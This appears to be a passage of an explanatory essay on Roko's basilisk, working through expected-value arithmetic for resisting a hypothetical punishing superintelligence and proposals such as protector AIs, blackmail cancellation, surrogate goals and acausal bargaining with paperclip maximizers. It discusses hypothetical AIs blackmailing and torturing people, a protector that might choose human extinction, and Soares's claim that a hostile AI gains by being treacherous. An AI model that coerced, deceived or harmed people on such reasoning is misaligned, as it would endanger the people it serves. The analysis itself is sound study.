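If each of the other 999 people independently has a 5% chance of giving in, the chance that 100 or more do so is less than one in a billion, and refusing is safe. If each has an 8% chance, the chance of 100 or more is over 1%, and a selfish person should help. The switch from refusing to helping comes at a little over 6%. Above that point, others can reason the same way, so the number of helpers would grow towards 1,000. People would probably not give in independently, since one alarming event could frighten many of them at once, which makes a sudden shift more likely than the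 calculation suggests. Evidence that most people reject the argument, such as the 2016 survey, makes refusing safer for everyone.

This calculation leaves out the harm that helpers do to other people. In the running example, helping saves a person 90 on average. Suppose a million other people would refuse and be punished. If someone's help raised the punisher's chance of existing by 1 in 11 billion, the expected harm to the others would cancel that saving. Anyone who cares about other people as much as themselves should therefore refuse, unless their help would raise the chance by even less. In that case, the punisher has almost nothing to gain by threatening them.

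### A punisher that nobody intended

People can choose a different AI only if they know what they are building. *Roko's basilisk* reports an argument by the science fiction writer Charles Stross that if a "seed AI" became superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, people alive today would have had only a very indirect role in creating the final result. Stross compared holding them responsible to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for not foreseeing what her descendants would do. He argued that the punishment would make no sense, but their indirect role also means that people might start with a harmless design and end up with a punisher.

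Agreeing not to help would not prevent such an accident. Suppose nine-tenths of p comes from AIs that would arise whether or not anyone feared them. Even perfect coordination would then lower p only from 0.0001 to 0.00009. However, an AI that would have existed anyway has gained nothing from people's fear, so it has no reason to carry out the punishment. If s is again the chance that it would punish refusers regardless, refusing has an expected loss of 90 × s and is the better choice as long as s is below about 11%.

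Some retellings treat the punisher as inevitable, which would make any choice about building it pointless. *Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* argues that Roko's reasoning shows at most that a punisher is inevitable if it is possible. The same reasoning would apply to endless variants, including an AI that tortures people for not creating it and also destroys the standard basilisk. They can't all exist, so the reasoning can't prove that any particular one will.

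### An AI built only to prevent the punisher

Another version of that destroyer would leave out the torture. In *A counter to Roko's basilisk*, a short LessWrong post dated 5 March 2019, the user Loch asked what would happen if someone devoted their life to creating a superintelligent AI whose only function was to prevent the basilisk's creation. Loch did not explain how the AI would do this, and asked readers whether it could save people.

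A protective AI would not have to become a basilisk itself, torturing people who had not helped to prevent the first one, although one commenter thought it would. Such an AI would have a motive to threaten people only if it needed their help and could not get it any other way, and its builders could recruit supporters without threats.

Another commenter asked whether there was a good way to achieve the AI's goal that "doesn't start with 'destroy humanity'". An AI that cared only about preventing a punisher might decide that human extinction was the safest method, since nobody would be left to build one. The xkcd comic about an AI that wants to stay in its box raised a similar problem. In *Todays xkcd*, Yudkowsky criticised the design of an AI that would manipulate outside events to make sure it never left the box. Another reader imagined the AI ending all life on Earth so that nobody could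 open the box again.

A third commenter on Loch's post argued that anyone able to control or trust a superintelligence well enough for this job should give it a more sensible goal than preventing one specific bad outcome. This is the most convincing reply, because an AI that was good for people in general would also prevent the punisher, and it would have no reason to kill everyone to do so.

Even a well-meant project could do more harm than good. Suppose it halves p from 0.0001 to 0.00005, which reduces the average loss for each person at risk by 50. If dying means a loss of 1,000, the project is not worth doing if it has more than a 5% chance of killing everyone. If dying is as bad as the punishment, the limit is 1 in 20,000. Both limits are too high, because many of the people who might die would never have heard of the punisher and so were never at risk from it. The protector would also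 have to be built before the punisher, and research on it might lead to the punisher being built sooner.

Some people may fear that trying to build a protector would make them a target. The blogger Ziz LaSota wrote that she came to believe she would be tortured by "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" if she persisted in trying to save the world. As with Roko's threat, the AIs may have no reason to follow through once they exist.

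### Cancelling the effects of blackmail

In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky suggested that one of a friendly AI's tasks could be to protect people from blackmail. It would "cancel out the impact of anyone motivated by true rather than imagined blackmail", so that no superintelligence would have a motive to blackmail anyone. If a real threat from a distant AI led someone to do what that AI wanted, the friendly AI would later undo the results.

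People who refuse blackmail lower y, the chance that the target yields. A protector lowers D, what the threatener gains when they do. It can therefore protect people who are too frightened to refuse. If it cancels a share r of the threatener's gain, the threat is worth, on average,

y × D × (1 − r) − (1 − y) × k

where k is the cost of follow-through. With Bob's figures, D = 10 and k = 1, the results are these:

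| Chance that the target yields | No protector | Half cancelled | 90% cancelled | All cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +10 | +5 | +1 | 0 |
| 50% | +4.5 | +2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 10% | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.9 |

If the target yields half the time, cancelling 90% of Bob's gain is enough to remove his motive. If the target always yields, the protector must cancel all of the gain, and Bob still breaks even rather than losing, because he never has to carry out the threat. Any small loss from making the threat would then deter him.

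To cancel the gains from blackmail, the protector needs enough power to reverse what the target did. It also needs to know who acted because of real blackmail. Help from someone frightened by a blog post gives no AI a motive to blackmail, so the protector can leave it alone. Without that distinction, it would have to examine the motives of everyone who had ever worked on AI. Finally, the protector deters a threatener only if the threatener can predict that the protector will exist and cancel those gains.

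The plan works best against a distant AI that wants people to change something in a world the protector controls. Roko's punisher instead wants people to help bring it into existence, and the effect of that help is much harder to cancel. In futures where they succeed, the punisher may be the most powerful agent, and the protector may not exist at all.

A friendly AI could still influence the punisher's policy by what it does in the futures it controls. In the earlier example, punishing was worth 109,890 to the AI and never punishing was worth 100,000, a difference of 9,890. Suppose a friendly AI controls half of all futures, whatever the punisher's policy. In those futures, it could spend resources on the punisher's goals, but only if the punisher would not have punished anyone had it come to power. To outweigh the 9,890, this spending would have to be worth more than 19,780 to the punisher,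 or about 2% of what existing is worth to it. But this would reward the punisher for good behaviour instead of cancelling its blackmail. It would also work only on an AI that cares about what happens in futures where it doesn't exist. An AI that wants to fill the universe with something might care, but one that wants only to survive would not.

### Destroying agents that invert others' values

A protector could also attack the threatener directly. Yudkowsky has suggested a rule for attacking "utility function inverters". An agent's utility function measures how much it values each outcome, and an inverter threatens to bring about the outcomes its victim values least. The punisher is an inverter because it threatens people with torture. An agent that refuses to trade is not an inverter, because it leaves the other side no worse off than if they had never met.

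In his comment on commitment races, Yudkowsky gave the rule as "destroy all utility-function inverters (but do not invert their own utility functions)". He imagined children learning it as a commandment in dath ilan, his fictional world. He reasoned that sane agents don't want to live in a reality where such threats are a normal part of bargaining. An agent that tortured an inverter in return, instead of destroying it, would add to the number of inverters.

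Following the second half of Yudkowsky's rule makes deterrence somewhat harder, because the protector must be about twice as good at catching punishers. Suppose a protector might catch a punisher and destroy it before it achieves anything it values. The policy of punishing is worth 109,890 without a protector, but its value falls below 100,000 once the chance of being caught is about 9%. If the protector instead left the punisher with a loss as large as the gain it would otherwise have made, a 4.5% chance would be enough.

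The rule is not itself blackmail under the revised motive test. The protector would have reason to destroy an inverter even if this deterred no others, because an inverter left alone may hurt someone. The rule is still dangerous if agents disagree about who counts as an inverter. Kokotajlo's two AIs, which define bullying differently, could each decide that the other deserves destruction. The rule is also useless in any future where nobody is strong enough to destroy the punisher.

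### Giving threats a harmless target

Deterrence sometimes fails, and then the threatener may carry out the threat. Tobias Baumann, who studies ways to prevent extreme suffering in the future, proposed surrogate goals to make such failures less harmful. An AI's builders would give it an extra goal that nobody else cares about, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of an exact size. The AI would treat a threat to make the sphere as seriously as a threat to hurt people, so a threatener could threaten to make the sphere instead. If the AI refused to give in and the threatener carried out that threat, nobody would suffer.

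Suppose an AI acts on Alice's behalf and gives in to half of Bob's threats. Without a surrogate goal, she loses 10 half the time and 1,000,000 the other half, an average of 500,005. With one, she loses an average of 5. Bob gets as much from the AI as before and has no reason to object, provided that making the sphere takes him no more resources than punishing Alice would.

Bob will go back to threatening Alice if the AI gives in less often to threats about spheres than to threats about her, but if it gives in more often, it will attract more threats and give up more. A surrogate that is too easy to attack also invites threats. When Bob lost 1 by carrying out a threat, the AI could safely yield to him up to 9.1% of the time. If he lost only 0.1 by carrying out a threat against a sphere, that limit would fall to about 1%, so some threats that had not been worth making would become worthwhile.

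People can't use surrogate goals against the basilisk, because nobody can choose to dread a platinum sphere as much as torture. An AI that could predict them would see that they were pretending. The method is better suited to threats between AIs whose builders can design their goals. It also fails against an AI that values punishment for its own sake, because making a sphere would not satisfy it.

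### Paying hostile AIs to spare people

*Could Roko's basilisk acausally bargain with a paperclip maximizer?*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests that a benevolent AI could also make acausal offers to other superintelligences, which may be better than humans at acausal bargaining. One example is a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which would destroy humanity to use the material. The benevolent AI would simulate many hostile AIs like this one and use part of its own universe to further the goals of those that spare humans.

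A paperclip maximizer that had just taken over the Earth would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. If it left people their solar system and turned everything else into paperclips, it would lose very little if it was in the real world, and might gain far more paperclips if it was in a simulation. The proposal assumes that a benevolent AI is slightly more likely to run the simulations than any other particular kind of AI, because people have at least a small preference for building a benevolent one.

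Let f be the probability that people build a benevolent AI, and suppose that otherwise they build a hostile one. An agent that chooses its policy before knowing which AI will exist should accept the deal if

f × payment > (1 − f) × value of the solar system

The smallest payment that would be enough depends on f:

| Chance of a benevolent AI | Payment needed, in solar systems |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
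| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |

An AI that controlled billions of galaxies could easily provide any of these. The person who made the proposal worried that if many hostile AIs accepted, the benevolent AI might not have enough of the universe to give them all what it had offered. But for agents that choose policies in this way, the number of possible hostile AIs makes no difference. If there are 1,000 equally likely ones, each is only a thousandth as likely to exist as a single candidate would be, and needs only a thousandth of the resources.

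The worry returns for hostile AIs that follow causal decision theory (CDT). Such an AI knows that it exists, so it considers only the chance that it is simulated. If each of the 1,000 AIs puts that chance at 1%, each must be offered something worth 99 solar systems. The total of 99,000 is still feasible, but it now grows with the number of AIs.

In the comments, Radford Neal pointed out that the paperclip maximizer's reasoning is entirely causal, because if it is in a simulation, sparing the simulated people causes the benevolent AI to make real paperclips. Only the benevolent AI needs acausal reasoning, to justify making and keeping the offer. The proposer agreed. The deal could therefore work on a hostile AI that rejects all the theories behind Roko's argument.

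The proposer compared this benevolent AI with one that follows CDT. If people succeed in building the CDT version, they keep the whole universe, but if a paperclip maximizer comes first, their work gains them nothing. With the bargaining version, people give up a little of the universe if they succeed and may survive if they fail. Work that makes a benevolent AI more likely also strengthens its offer, even if the AI never exists.

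One commenter objected that, like Pascal's wager, the argument is extremely sensitive to the relative sizes of tiny probabilities that rest on little evidence. Other simulators might reward the paperclip maximizer for something else entirely. Nate Soares, co-author of the FDT paper, has made the same objection to similar hopes. He asks why simulators would reward an AI for being nice to people and not for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. One partial answer is that people are trying to build a benevolent AI and nobody is trying to build one that loves corkscrews, but this works only if the effort to build a benevolent AI has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

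Soares also expects a superintelligence to be able to tell when it is in the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it. An AI could test for this by solving problems whose answers take enormous computation to find but little to check, such as factoring certain very large numbers. If he is right, a CDT paperclip maximizer would refuse the deal. An agent that chooses policies in advance could still accept, because its reason for accepting doesn't depend on doubting that it is in the real world.

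His main argument against bargaining with hostile AIs does not apply here. Some people hoped that an AI following a logical decision theory would spare humanity because such agents cooperate. He replied that people can't tell an honest AI from a treacherous one, so an AI does better by being treacherous. In this proposal, a benevolent superintelligence, which may be able to tell the difference, does the checking.

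Soares's more relevant point is that benevolent agents elsewhere can create good lives with the fewest resources in the worlds they already control. When f is 10%, a benevolent AI must give up nine solar systems in its own future to spare one in a hostile AI's, and those nine could support many more people. The deal is then worthwhile only if the benevolent AI cares more about saving the people already alive than about creating new ones. Soares doesn't rule out a small success, and accepts that an AI would give up a star system more readily than a galaxy.

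Another commenter compared the proposal to Rolf Nelson's 2007 idea of AI deterrence. A benevolent AI could try to deter hostile AIs by making their simulated copies suffer, but Soares argues that an AI following a logical decision theory would ignore this threat, as it would others. A benevolent AI that tortured copies would also be a utility function inverter, and offering rewards instead avoids both problems.

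The same offer could cover punishers by rewarding only AIs that neither kill nor torture people. A punisher would have some reason to take it seriously because, like Bostrom's civilizations, it could never be sure it wasn't in a simulation. People don't have to settle the terms now. In 2010 Yudkowsky wrote that any acausal trade worth doing was "exactly the sort of thing you leave up to an FAI" (a friendly AI). People can improve the offer without any acausal reasoning by making it more likely that they build a benevolent AI.
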